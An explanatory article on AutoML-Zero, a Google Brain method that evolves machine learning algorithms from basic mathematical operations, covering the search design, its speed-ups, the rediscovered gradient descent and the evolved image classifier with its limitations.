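# AutoML-Zero: evolving machine learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations

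## How AutoML-Zero represents and searches for learning algorithms

AutoML-Zero is a method of finding machine learning algorithms by computer search. Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le developed it at Google Brain, ran the experiments in 2019 and presented them at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020. The search starts from empty programs. It adds, removes and alters lines at random, tests the new programs on small image classification problems, and makes more copies of the ones that do well. Each line performs only basic mathematics, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) wanted to show that this process could produce complete learning algorithms, including both the part that makes predictions and the part that improves them as examples come in.

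AutoML-Zero belongs to automated machine learning (AutoML), the use of computer search to design parts of a machine learning system. In the 2010s, most AutoML work searched for neural network architectures, and it mostly rearranged layers that human experts had already designed. For example, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used a search space (the set of all candidates that a search could produce) of networks with a fixed outer structure of stacked modules. The search varied only the wiring inside two types of module, built from eight operations that were mostly convolutions and pooling layers, the standard components of image networks. People had chosen everything else, including how the network learned. The resulting classifier set a new record on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs.

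White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, describe the choice of search space as a trade-off. A small space with many hand-picked decisions makes a strong architecture easy to find, while a large space of primitive parts takes longer to search but leaves room for something truly new. Real and his co-authors objected to small, hand-picked spaces because human-designed components bias the results towards existing designs, and because composing the space carefully takes expert time that AutoML should save. Real and Liang (2020), in their blog post *AutoML-Zero*, compared the usual practice to building a house out of prefabricated rooms, and their own to starting with bricks and mortar.

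Before AutoML-Zero, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994), in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, evolved readable formulas for updating the weights of a neural network. Their best formula beat backpropagation, the standard method, on the tasks they tried. Radi and Poli, in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, later objected that the 1994 search had a very strong bias because its building blocks were just the ingredients of backpropagation: a neuron's input, the error at its output and the derivative of its response. The 1994 search also began with the network already in place, whereas AutoML-Zero supplies neither a network nor a gradient.

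### The machine learning involved

A model is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a picture, into a prediction. Its weights are its adjustable numbers. In a linear model, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, $\hat{y} = w \cdot x$. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance $(y - \hat{y})^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer, called the label.

Gradient descent reduces the loss by adjusting the weights in small steps. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. For the linear model this comes down to

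$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step (and absorbs a factor of 2).

A two-layer neural network adds a stage between the input and the output. It multiplies the input by a matrix of weights $W$, applies the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, to each resulting number, and takes a weighted sum: $\hat{y} = u \cdot \max(0, Wx)$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear model. The weights $u$ get the same kind of update as before. To get the gradient for $W$, backpropagation starts with the error at the output, multiplies it by $u$, and sets the result to zero wherever ReLU gave zero. This measures how much each row of $W$ contributed to the error.

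### Programs and their memory

An AutoML-Zero program works on a small memory with separate slots for scalars, vectors and matrices, labelled s0, s1, v0, m0 and so on. Vectors have $F$ entries, where $F$ is the number of input features in the task, and matrices are $F \times F$. The main image experiments used 8 scalar, 14 vector and 3 matrix slots.

Every program has three functions. Setup initialises the memory, Predict makes a prediction, and Learn updates the memory once the label is available. Each function is a plain list of instructions, with no loops or branches. In the main experiments Setup and Predict could each have up to 21 instructions and Learn up to 45. Linear regression by gradient descent, written by hand in this format, looks like this:

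```
Setup:     s3 = 0.01            # learning rate
Predict:   s1 = dot(v1, v0)     # weights v1, features v0
Learn:     s2 = s0 - s1         # label minus prediction
           s2 = s3 * s2
           v2 = s2 * v0
           v1 = v1 + v2         # update the weights
```

Each instruction specifies a basic operation, or op, and the addresses it reads from and writes to. Some ops also take constants, such as the 0.01 above, which the search has to find as well. The team chose the 65 ops by imagining a school curriculum that stops before calculus. They cover arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials and logarithms, vectors and matrices, means and standard deviations, and random numbers. The team deliberately left out derivatives, so the search has to build any gradient from ordinary multiplications and additions.

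The available operations include the entry-by-entry maximum of two vectors, which gives ReLU in a single instruction, and a step function that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, which is the slope of ReLU. A designer who had never seen a neural network might not have included both. Real and colleagues concede that some implicit bias remains, though their examples concern algorithms that the program format makes hard to find. Programs process one example at a time, which rules out techniques that work on batches. They also have no loops or function calls, so the search has to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

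To evaluate a program on one task, the system runs this procedure:

```
set every memory slot to zero
run Setup once

for each training example (features x, label y):
    put x in v0
    run Predict                   # the answer is whatever s1 now holds
    squash s1 to between 0 and 1
    put y in s0
    run Learn

for each validation example (x, y):
    put x in v0
    run Predict                   # Learn never runs here
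    squash s1 to between 0 and 1
    compare s1 with y and record the loss

return the average loss
```

The squashing step turns an arbitrary number into a probability, which suits a choice between two classes. An example's label enters the memory only after Predict has run, so a program cannot copy it as its prediction. The memory persists from one example to the next, and learning consists only of Learn storing values there that Predict reads later. When the search uses several tasks, a program's score is its median result across them.

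With 14 vector slots, a single instruction that adds two vectors has $14^3 = 2{,}744$ versions, before any choice of op or position. The search space differs from other large ones in that nearly all of its programs compute nothing useful. White and colleagues count $10^{35}$ architectures in the space that the 2018 image classifiers came from, but all of those are networks made of working layers. In AutoML-Zero, a good program can be as rare as one in $10^{12}$ even for a trivial task. The search therefore has to test enormous numbers of programs, which is possible only if each test takes very little compute.

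### Proxy tasks

The target problem was CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, each made up of 3,072 numbers. During the search, the team replaced it with proxy tasks, which were smaller and needed less compute. To make each one, they picked two of the ten classes, such as ships and frogs, for the program to tell apart. They then multiplied every picture by a matrix of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which reduced the 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, and standardised the results.

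Ten classes give 45 pairs. With 100 random matrices for each pair, this makes 4,500 tasks, each with 8,000 training and 2,000 validation examples. The search used the tasks from 36 pairs. The tasks from the other 9 pairs were used to select among the programs that different search runs had produced. Because the split holds out pairs rather than classes, the selection tasks are mostly new pairings of classes that also appeared in the search tasks.

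As a side effect, the projection discards information about which pixels were neighbours, because each new number mixes all the pixels of the picture. A program that exploited the layout of an image would therefore have no advantage on these tasks, even if the ops made such a program easy to write.

### One cycle of evolution

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, all empty at the start. The main experiments use a population of 100. In each cycle, the system draws 10 programs at random, copies the one with the best score and, with probability 0.9, mutates the copy. It then evaluates the copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest program, regardless of its score.

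A mutation is one of three changes, chosen with equal probability:

- It inserts a random instruction at a random place in one of the three functions, or removes one. Removal is twice as likely as insertion, to stop programs from growing without need.
- It randomises every instruction in one function.
- It alters one argument of one instruction. An address changes to another random address. A constant gets multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, and its sign flips one time in ten.

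The rule of dropping the oldest program comes from the 2018 work on image classifiers. The more usual rule is to drop the worst program in the sample, but then a good program can stay in the population indefinitely, and its descendants crowd out alternatives and narrow the search too early. With the age rule, every program in a population of 100 lasts for 100 cycles, so a good design survives longer only through its copies. The best program has a one in ten chance of being in each sample, so the search copies it about ten times on average before removing it, and mutates roughly nine of those copies.

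### Making the search fast enough

With small tasks and highly optimised code, the system evaluated 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core. The 2018 search evaluated 20,000 networks in about a week on 450 graphics processors. In their entry for the Humies, a prize for evolutionary computation, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) reported that a single AutoML-Zero experiment evaluated a trillion programs in total. If that experiment ran for five days on 10,000 cores, the scale of their main experiments, it averaged about 230 programs per core per second. The higher rates therefore presumably apply only to the smaller tasks.

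Functional equivalence checking speeds up the search by avoiding repeat evaluations of programs that behave identically. Such programs are common because many mutations have no effect, such as adding an instruction that writes to a slot nothing reads. The system trains each new program for just 10 steps, runs it on 10 validation examples, truncates the 20 resulting predictions to limited precision, and hashes them into a single integer that serves as the program's fingerprint. If the same fingerprint is already in a table of 100,000 recent ones, the system reuses the stored score. The duplicate still joins the population, because two programs that behave identically now may respond differently to the next mutation. Real and colleagues report a fourfold speed-up from this check. *Evolving symbolic density functionals* (2022) describes a very similar fingerprint in a search for formulas used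 in quantum chemistry.

Hurdles, which So had earlier used in a search for language model architectures, stop weak programs partway through training. To continue, a program has to reach the 75th percentile of the distinct accuracies in the population, so the threshold changes as the population does. The paper reports a further fivefold gain from hurdles, although the supplement gives the saving as 75% of the computation, which would be fourfold. The system also stops any program that produces infinite or undefined numbers, makes a very large error on a training example, or takes more than four times as long as a plain neural network. The time limit is necessary in practice, but it also excludes any algorithm much slower than those people already use.

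The remaining gains came from running many searches in parallel. Each process evolved its own population on its own core. It periodically sent 50 programs to a central server and received 50 in return, drawn at random from all the processes. This migration let useful discoveries spread without making every population the same. To add variety, half of the processes in the main experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, instead of CIFAR-10.

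### How much each upgrade contributed

The team tested these additions in an ablation, comparing the method with and without particular components. To save computation, they allowed only the ops needed for a neural network with gradient descent and shrank each picture to 16 numbers. They ran each version 30 times, with each run lasting five days on 1,000 processes. The table gives the average accuracy of the best program from each run, measured on unseen CIFAR-10 tasks, and the share of runs whose best program beat a plain neural network's score of 0.750.

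| Search method | Best accuracy | Share of runs beating the network |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution alone | 0.703 | 0.00 |
| + migration | 0.707 | 0.00 |
| + functional equivalence checking | 0.724 | 0.13 |
| + MNIST on half the processes | 0.729 | 0.27 |
| + hurdles | 0.738 | 0.53 |

The upgrades clearly improve the search overall, but their individual effects are less clear. With only 30 runs, the margins on the shares of successful runs are wide (0.27 ± 0.16 and 0.53 ± 0.18 for the last two rows). The team also added the upgrades in one fixed order, so the table doesn't show how hurdles would perform without the fingerprints. With all the upgrades, slightly more than half of the runs exceed the network's 0.750, but the average is still below it, so the unsuccessful runs must fall well short. When all of the processes used MNIST and hurdles were off, the share of successful runs fell back to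 zero.

Using more processes mattered at least as much as any of the upgrades. The full method beat the network in 10% of runs with 100 processes and in none with 10.

Three years later, much of the same group returned to equivalence checking in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the 2020 paper had not controlled for overfitting, so the improvement in its final results could not be attributed to the technique. Overfitting here means that the search settles on programs specialized to the search tasks, and a faster search has more opportunity to do that. This criticism seems slightly at odds with the 2020 ablation, which measured accuracy on unseen tasks, but the later experiments are better evidence. They compared searches with and without the cache of stored scores, on equal computing budgets, in AutoML-Zero and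 three other settings (two kinds of architecture search and a search for reinforcement learning algorithms). For AutoML-Zero and two of the others, the team also re-evaluated the best discoveries on data not used in the search. The cache made the search faster in every setting, the final results were equal or better, and the advantage persisted on the new data.

The speed gains ranged from twofold to tenfold and came from not retraining repeated candidates. If a fraction $h$ of candidates repeat earlier ones, and fingerprinting takes almost no compute next to full training, the search fully trains only the remaining $1 - h$, so the speed-up is close to $1/(1-h)$. In every experiment that Gillard and colleagues plotted, more than half of the candidates were repeats, which gives at least a twofold speed-up. By the same formula, the fourfold figure from 2020 would mean that about three quarters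 of the programs were repeats.

Caching also has a drawback when scores are noisy. If a program gets a high score by chance, it and all its functional duplicates keep that score for as long as the entry stays in the table, so they have more descendants than their quality warrants. Gillard and colleagues found that caching still helped under moderate noise. They also tried averaging repeated evaluations of the same fingerprint instead of storing the first one, with encouraging but preliminary results.

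## Rediscovering gradient descent and adapting it to the task

AutoML-Zero needs its speed because working programs are very rare in its search space. To measure how rare they are, Real and colleagues started with linear regression, one of the simplest learning problems. They compared evolution with random search, which generates programs independently and keeps the best one.

### Evolution against random search

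Each task had 1,000 training and 100 validation examples. Each example was a vector $x$ of eight random numbers with the label $u \cdot x$, where the random vector $u$ stayed the same within a task and differed between tasks. The team had to simplify the search because random search would otherwise have found nothing. They allowed only the ops that a hand-written solution needs and fixed the program at that solution's length: five lines for Setup, one for Predict and four for Learn. Mutations therefore could not insert or remove lines, and the initial programs were random instead of empty.

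A program counted as acceptable if its average error was lower than that of a hand-written linear regression trained by gradient descent. Random search found about one acceptable program in 10 million, and evolution found them about five times as often. In many earlier AutoML search spaces, good solutions were so common that random search could compete with more advanced methods.

The team made the same measurement on three other problems. One was easier because the search only had to find the Learn function. The other two used affine labels, $u \cdot x + a$, where the constant $a$ also varies between tasks. A complete affine program has 14 lines instead of 10.

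| Problem | Random programs per success | Evolution's advantage | Programs per success with evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Learn only | $10^6$ | 2.9 | 0.3 million |
| Linear, whole program | $10^7$ | 5.6 | 2 million |
| Affine, Learn only | $10^9$ | 150 | 7 million |
| Affine, whole program | $10^{12}$ | 23,000 | 40 million |

The last column is the first number divided by the second, so it is only a rough guide. Random search needs a million times as much computation for the hardest problem as for the easiest, while evolution needs a little over a hundred times as much.

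These figures probably understate evolution's advantage, since the team counted at most one success per run, even though a single run can produce many copies of the same good program. Most runs still failed, because each evaluated only 10,000 programs, or 100,000 on the hardest problem. Evolution found linear regression once per 2 million programs, so roughly one run in 200 succeeded on that task.

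The "1 in $10^{12}$" figure for the rarity of good programs comes from the bottom row, as does the claim in Real and colleagues' blog post that evolution was tens of thousands of times faster than random search. The $10^{12}$ figure is for fitting a linear function plus a constant, with a short list of ops and a fixed program length, though the newsletter The Batch, in *Beyond Neural Architecture Search*, applied it to classifying CIFAR-10 images. The team never measured how rare good programs are for image tasks. They are presumably much rarer, because random search found no solutions once the data became nonlinear.

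The gap grows because random search has to get every line right at once, so each further line that a solution needs multiplies the odds against it. The Learn function of linear regression, for example, has four lines. With four allowed ops, four scalar slots and three vector slots, random lines reproduce one particular version of it about once in a billion tries. The measured rate was one in a million, presumably because about a thousand other versions are equivalent but use different addresses or a different line order.

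Evolution can build on partial solutions instead. On the affine tasks, the squared label averages 9, of which $u \cdot x$ contributes 8 and the constant 1. A program that learns $u$ and ignores the constant therefore removes most of the error. Evolution can find such a program first, copy it many times, and add the constant later.

### Learning from a teacher network

For nonlinear data, the team wanted tasks that certainly had a good solution within the search space. They labelled the examples with a "teacher", a two-layer neural network with random weights:

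$$y = u \cdot \max(0, Mx),$$

where $M$ is an $8 \times 8$ matrix and $u$ a vector. A program with the same structure and the right weights would reproduce these labels exactly.

When the search used a single task, it found the teacher's prediction function and wrote the teacher's weights into the program as constants. This works well for a single task. The teacher never changes, so a program gains nothing by learning the weights from examples if evolution can store them in the code.

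With many tasks, for example 100, each task had its own teacher, and constants no longer worked. The memory is reset to zero before every task and the code is the same for all of them, so the training labels, which only Learn can read, are the only information about a particular teacher. Since $u$ is as likely to be positive as negative, the labels for any given input average to zero across teachers, so no fixed set of weights can do better on average than always predicting zero. Fitting one teacher doesn't help either, because a program's score is its median over the tasks. To score well, a program has to adjust its weights in response to the labels, and under these conditions backpropagation code appeared.

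The search ran on 1,000 processes in four equal groups, which tested programs on amounts of data ranging from 100 examples of a single task to 100,000 examples from each of 100 tasks. The small tests needed little compute, so the search could try many candidates. The large ones could show whether a program had really learned or had fit the data by luck.

### The evolved program

The program below is the one Real and colleagues published, with redundant lines removed and new comments added. `gaussian` draws random numbers with a given mean and standard deviation, `heaviside` is the step function, and `outer` multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another to make a matrix.

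```
Setup:
  m1 = gaussian(-1e-10, 9e-09)   # first-layer weights W
  s3 = 4.1                       # learning rate
  v4 = gaussian(-0.033, 0.01)    # output weights u

Predict:
  v6 = dot(m1, v0)               # Wx
  v7 = maximum(0, v6)            # ReLU: negatives become 0
  s1 = dot(v7, v4)               # the prediction

Learn:
  v3 = heaviside(v6)             # 1 where Wx is positive, else 0
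  s1 = s0 - s1                   # label minus prediction
  s2 = s1 * s3                   # error times learning rate
  v2 = s2 * v3                   # change to u
  v3 = v2 * v4                   # error sent back through u
  m0 = outer(v3, v0)             # change to W
  m1 = m1 + m0                   # apply the change to W
  v4 = v2 + v4                   # apply the change to u
```

To illustrate one step of learning with invented numbers, suppose the features are $x = (1, 2)$ and the label is 4. The rows of $W$ are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the output weights are $u = (1.5, 1)$, and the learning rate is 0.01 instead of the evolved 4.1.

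1. Predict computes $Wx = (2, -1)$. ReLU turns this into $(2, 0)$, and the prediction is $1.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 3$.
2. Learn applies the step function to $(2, -1)$ and gets $(1, 0)$. The error is $4 - 3 = 1$, which becomes 0.01 after multiplication by the learning rate.
3. The change to $u$ is $0.01 \times (1, 0) = (0.01, 0)$.
4. Multiplying that entry by entry with the old $u$ gives $(0.015, 0)$, the share of the error that belongs to each row of $W$.
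5. The outer product with $x$ gives the change to $W$: $(0.015, 0.03)$ for the first row and zero for the second, which ReLU had switched off.
6. The first row of $W$ is now $(1.015, 0.53)$, and $u$ is $(1.51, 1)$.

If Predict runs again on the same input, the first entry of $Wx$ is $1.015 + 0.53 \times 2 = 2.075$ and the prediction is $1.51 \times 2.075 \approx 3.133$, so one step has moved the prediction from 3 towards 4.

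The change to $W$ matches gradient descent exactly, but the change to $u$ only approximates it. The exact gradient multiplies the error by the output of ReLU, $(2, 0)$, whereas the evolved program multiplies it by the slope of ReLU, $(1, 0)$. The exact version would give $u = (1.52, 1)$ and a new prediction of about 3.154. The approximation still works because the slope is positive exactly where the output is positive, so each output weight moves in the right direction, though by an amount that ignores how active its neuron was. The evolved program also needs only eight lines, whereas a direct version of the exact gradient takes nine, which is how many Learn had.

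The learning rate of 4.1 is harder to understand. In the example above, it would change the prediction from 3 to about 183, and the teacher tasks had features and weights similar in size to those in the example. Real and colleagues do not explain how the program learned with such a large value.

### How much the team supplied

The search could choose from only three ops for Setup, three for Predict and eight for Learn. These were the ops of a two-layer network with gradient descent, and the evolved program uses each exactly once. They included the step function, which is the slope of ReLU, so the search did not have to construct it. The team also fixed the lengths at 21 lines for Setup, 3 for Predict and 9 for Learn.

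The paper's introduction says this search started from empty programs. However, the description of the experiment and the supplement both specify random initial programs, the only option compatible with fixed program lengths.

Radi and Poli had objected that the 1994 search for learning rules was given the ingredients of backpropagation ready-made. A milder form of this objection applies to the teacher experiment. Its search had to compute the error signal and each neuron's share of the error from the contents of memory, but the team had removed every op that would have led it towards a different kind of algorithm.

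Evolution still had to find the order of the lines, the addresses that connect them and the constants. Random lines built from the allowed ops would match the eleven lines of Predict and Learn about once in $10^{32}$ tries. Many other arrangements compute the same thing, so the true odds are better, but they were still too low for random search to succeed. It is less clear how reliably evolution succeeds, because the team reported only one run of this experiment. They acknowledged that teacher data and hand-picked ops favour known algorithms, and dropped both when they evolved image classifiers from empty programs.

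### Adapting the network to different tasks

The last set of experiments tested whether the type of task affects what evolves. In their blog post, Real and colleagues wrote that a machine that invents tools is more impressive if it produces a hammer after seeing nails than if it produces one at random. To save computing time, every run began with copies of the evolved network above.

With the restrictions on ops and length removed, Predict and Learn could use 58 ops each, and programs could grow to the full length allowed in the image experiments. The tasks came from CIFAR-10, with each image reduced to 16 numbers. The team changed one aspect of the training at a time, ran each version 30 times, and counted how often a particular technique appeared. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

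| Challenge | Training | Control | Technique | Runs with it | Control runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 80 examples, 100 epochs | 800 examples, 100 epochs | Noisy ReLU | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Fast training | 800 examples, 10 epochs | 800 examples, 100 epochs | Learning-rate decay | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten classes | Ten-class tasks | Two-class tasks | Learning rate from mean weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

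**Learning-rate decay** gives the clearest result. In the published example, the learning rate starts at 0.37 and every call of Learn replaces it with its own arctangent. For a small positive number $z$, $\arctan z \approx z - z^3/3$, so the rate shrinks a little each time. Real and colleagues describe the schedule as nearly exponential, but repeating the arctangent actually gives a power law. After $t$ steps the rate is approximately

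$$\eta_t \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\eta_0^2 + 2t/3}},$$

where $\eta_0$ is the starting rate. It falls to about 0.04 after 1,000 steps and 0.014 after 8,000, the full length of the short training. Large early steps bring the weights close to good values quickly, and small later ones let them settle.

The control differs only in the number of epochs, so the shorter training must be what favours decay. Decay takes a single new line. A random mutation inserts that line about once in 160,000 attempts, and 1,000 processes make that many attempts in minutes. The control runs almost certainly produced the line many times too, but it usually didn't spread, so the difference is unlikely to come from how hard decay is to find.

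**Noisy ReLU** adds a random vector to $Wx$ before ReLU. A network that sees the same 80 examples 100 times can memorise them, and the noise makes each repetition slightly different. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training, counters memorisation in a similar way. In the raw code, Learn draws the noise for the next prediction. Since Learn never runs during validation, the noise stays at its last value, so the program behaves differently in training and in use, as dropout does.

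The evidence here is weaker. The paper reports $p < 0.0005$ for noisy ReLU appearing in 8 runs against 0, but Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.005 (two-sided), which is still hard to attribute to chance. A bigger problem is that the control runs had more training as well as more data. They took 80,000 steps, while training on 80 examples for 100 epochs takes only 8,000. The fast-training runs would make a better comparison because they had 800 examples and the same 8,000 steps, but Real and colleagues do not report how often noisy ReLU appeared in them. Even with 80 examples, 22 of the 30 runs did not use it.

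The ten-class result is the strangest of the three. The evolved programs take the mean of a weight matrix, make it positive, apply a sine and use the result as the learning rate, which therefore changes as the network learns. This happens far too often to be chance, but the team could not explain it. The control doesn't narrow down the cause much, because the ten-class tasks differed from it in having more classes, 45,000 training examples each, and labels and predictions that were vectors instead of single numbers.

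The paper reports how many runs each of the three techniques appeared in, but not how much accuracy each added. There are well-known reasons to expect decay and noise to help. The mean weight has no such support, and it may just have been close to a good learning rate on these tasks. Real and colleagues found similar coincidences in other evolved programs, including one that used the length of a vector as its learning rate. When they moved such programs to larger inputs, accuracy could drop sharply until they replaced the expression with a constant and tuned it.

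## Evolving an image classifier from empty programs

For their main experiment, Real and colleagues dropped the restrictions that had steered the search towards backpropagation. Every program started empty, Predict and Learn could each choose from 58 ops, and the functions could grow or shrink. The search used the small two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so the labels came from real image datasets instead of a teacher network.

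Each run used 10,000 processes, one per processor core, for about five days, or 1.2 million core-hours. This equals 137 years on a single core. The team did 20 runs, for a total of about 24 million core-hours if they all had the full configuration. Real and colleagues reported a trillion programs for a single experiment. That many random programs would contain about one solution to the affine regression problem, even with the much shorter list of ops used for that problem.

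### From fixed weights to gradient descent

The first useful programs were linear models with their weights written into the code, as Real and colleagues describe in their blog post. As in the teacher experiment, fixed weights suit only a single task. Such programs probably arose because half of the processes scored programs on just one task, while the other half used ten.

Gradient descent came next. The first version was flawed, but evolution corrected it fairly quickly and then began to improve both the predictions and the learning. According to *Optimization of Neural Network Designs*, a chapter of a textbook on evolving neural networks, ReLU and gradient normalisation appeared before the more sophisticated multiplicative interactions. The final program has no ReLU, so evolution must have discarded it along the way.

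In 13 of the 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The other seven runs used just as much compute but did not produce a program that beat the network. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 85%.

### The best program

The team ranked the candidates from the different runs on the held-out pairs and studied the best one. Four of its techniques improved its accuracy. They measured the effect of each one by removing it, tuning the program's constants again and recording the drop in validation accuracy.

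| Technique | Formula | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise | $a = x + u,\; b = x - u$ | 0.16 |
| Bilinear form | $o = a^\top W b$ | 1.46 |
| Normalised gradient | $g_W = g / \lVert g \rVert,\; g = \delta\, a b^\top$ | 1.20 |
| Accumulated weights | $W' = \sum_t W_t$ | 4.11 |

Here $x$ is the input, $u$ is a vector of random numbers, $W$ is the weight matrix, and $o$ is the output before squashing. The error $\delta$ is the label minus the predicted probability, and $W_t$ is the weight matrix after training step $t$.

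The code below is the evolved program with new comments, after an automatic clean-up removed about a third of its lines. It applies $a$ and $b$ in the opposite order from the formula, which only transposes $W$.

```
Setup:
  (empty)

Predict:
  v1 = v0 - v9               # b = x - u
  v5 = v0 + v9               # a = x + u
  v6 = dot(m1, v5)           # weights times a
  m1 = s2 * m2               # load the accumulated weights
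  s1 = dot(v6, v1)           # the prediction

Learn:
  s4 = s0 - s1               # error
  m1 = outer(v1, v0)         # needed only for its size
  s5 = sin(s4)               # close to the error itself
  s2 = norm(m1)
  s7 = s5 / s2               # error divided by that size
  v11 = s7 * v1
  m1 = outer(v11, v5)        # change to the weights
  m0 = m1 + m0               # current weights
  v9 = uniform(2e-3, 0.7)    # noise for the next example
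  s4 = std(m0)
  m2 = m2 + m0               # accumulated weights
  m1 = s4 * m0               # reload the current weights
```

Unlike a linear model, the evolved program multiplies features together in pairs. Without the noise, its output is

$$x^\top W x = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, x_i x_j,$$

so every entry of $W$ is the weight of one product. Suppose the correct class depends on whether two features have the same sign. No linear model can learn this rule, but the evolved program needs only one positive weight, on the product of those two features.

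This form also lets the program work without Setup. The memory starts at zero, and the gradient for $W$ depends on the error and the input, so learning can begin from zero weights. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network could not learn from zero weights, because all of its gradients would be zero.

Real and colleagues suspect that the noise keeps the program from memorising its training examples. It may also have a second effect, which shows up when the formula is multiplied out:

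$$(x+u)^\top W (x-u) = x^\top W x + u^\top (W - W^\top)\, x - u^\top W u.$$

The middle term is linear in $x$. Without noise, the program gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output, whatever its weights. The random numbers in the code lie between 0.002 and 0.7, so they don't average to zero, and they could also let the program use linear information. Neither effect can have been very important, though, because the loss of 0.16 points is not much larger than the 0.10-point spread between random seeds in the final test.

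Multiplying features makes the gradient grow with the square of the input's length, so without normalisation a few large inputs could dominate the learning. Real and colleagues write that the program scales the gradient to a length of 1. In the raw code, however, the program computes the length before including the error, so a large error still produces a larger step than a small one.

### Using different weights for training and validation

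The accumulated weights made the biggest difference. The most recent examples pull the current weights $W_t$ in one direction or another, and combining the weights from all steps smooths this out. Human researchers usually take the average. The evolved program keeps the sum, which is the average times a positive number. In a two-class task only the sign of the output decides the class, so both give the same accuracy.

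To make predictions with the sum while still training on the current weights, the program takes advantage of how the system calls its functions:

1. Predict uses whatever weights are in slot m1, and then loads the accumulated weights into that slot.
2. During training, Learn runs next. It updates the current weights and puts them back into m1, so the accumulated weights never affect a training prediction.
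3. During validation, Learn never runs. The accumulated weights stay in m1, and Predict uses them for every example after the first.

The program thus behaves differently in training and validation, although none of its instructions distinguishes between them. This works only because Learn does not run during validation. If it did, it would restore the current weights each time, and the program would never use the accumulated weights to make predictions.

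The 4.11 points are also more than twice the program's final lead over the two-layer network, which trained with plain gradient descent. Real and colleagues inserted each of the four techniques into simpler programs and found that each helped there too, but they don't report the accuracies. It is therefore hard to say how much of its lead the program would keep against a network that also averaged its weights.

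### Accuracy on full-size pictures

The search had used at most 256 numbers per picture. For the final test, the team used all 3,072 and tuned the program's three constants by random search, multiplying each by a factor between 0.001 and 1,000. A few hundred attempts were enough. They gave the two hand-designed baselines a generous amount of computation for tuning, as much as they had used to both discover and tune the evolved program.

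They then repeated the comparison on three other datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), a version of ImageNet with shrunken pictures, and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

| Two-class tasks from | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| Downsampled ImageNet | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
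| Fashion-MNIST | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the evolved program made about 10% fewer mistakes than the network. Real and colleagues give margins of 0.10 to 0.22 points for the three CIFAR-10 accuracies, but these cover only the variation between five random seeds. The test used 2,000 images, so sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.8 points. The evolved program's lead on all four datasets is better evidence than the CIFAR-10 result alone.

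Multiplying pixels together probably accounts for part of the evolved program's 29-point lead over logistic regression on SVHN. House numbers can be light on dark or dark on light, and switching between the two roughly reverses the sign of every pixel value relative to the average. This reverses a linear model's answer but doesn't change the product of two pixels.

None of these accuracies were close to the state of the art, in 2020 or since. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a two-class task, and both baselines were weak for their time. The network architecture that Real's group had evolved in 2018 could already sort CIFAR-10 pictures into all ten classes with over 97% accuracy. A later revision of the survey *AutoML* (2019) describes AutoML-Zero's network as much simpler than those from human designers or architecture search, but presents the approach as a promising way to design models with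 little human input.

### What the search space left out

The 2018 architecture relied on convolution, which AutoML-Zero could not express. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position in a picture, and the programs had no loop for moving the weights across the picture. The programs also could not express batch normalisation, another standard technique, because it rescales numbers inside a network using statistics from several examples at once.

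Deeper networks would have needed more memory and a separate discovery for each layer. The best program uses all three of its matrix slots: one for the current weights, one for the accumulated weights and one for the weights that Predict will use next. This left no room for a second layer with its own accumulated weights.

Real and colleagues acknowledge the missing techniques and suggest adding loops, function calls and memory slots that can hold several examples. They expect large gains from a better search space because there had been such gains in architecture search, where comparable experiments went from hundreds of graphics processors to one within two years. That precedent may not apply well here, because architecture search spaces were full of good solutions from the start. Almost all the programs in AutoML-Zero's space are useless, and loops and function calls would add many more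 useless ones. These additions could still be worthwhile if they made good programs much shorter.

Better search methods may be possible. The team briefly tried crossover, which combines parts of two parent programs, and a geographic structure for the population, but neither helped.

### Repairing and reading the evolved code

Moving an evolved program to a new dataset often required manual repairs. Most learning algorithms need new hyperparameters when the data changes, and a computer can search for them if they are constants in the code. But evolution doesn't favor a constant over an expression that happens to have the right value. Real and colleagues call this problem hyperparameter coupling.

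For example, in the program that used the length of a vector as its learning rate, a vector of standardised features would have a length of about 4 with 16 features and about 55 with 3,072. The learning rate would become 14 times as large just because the pictures were bigger. Tuning the program's constants doesn't solve this, because the learning rate isn't one of them. Someone first has to find the expression in the code that sets it.

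Coupling also makes it harder to choose between programs, because a good design can look bad on new data until somebody repairs it. Real and colleagues found the repairs time-consuming and hoped later work would automate them. The same gap between small search tasks and real ones later arose in the search that produced Lion, an optimizer for training neural networks.

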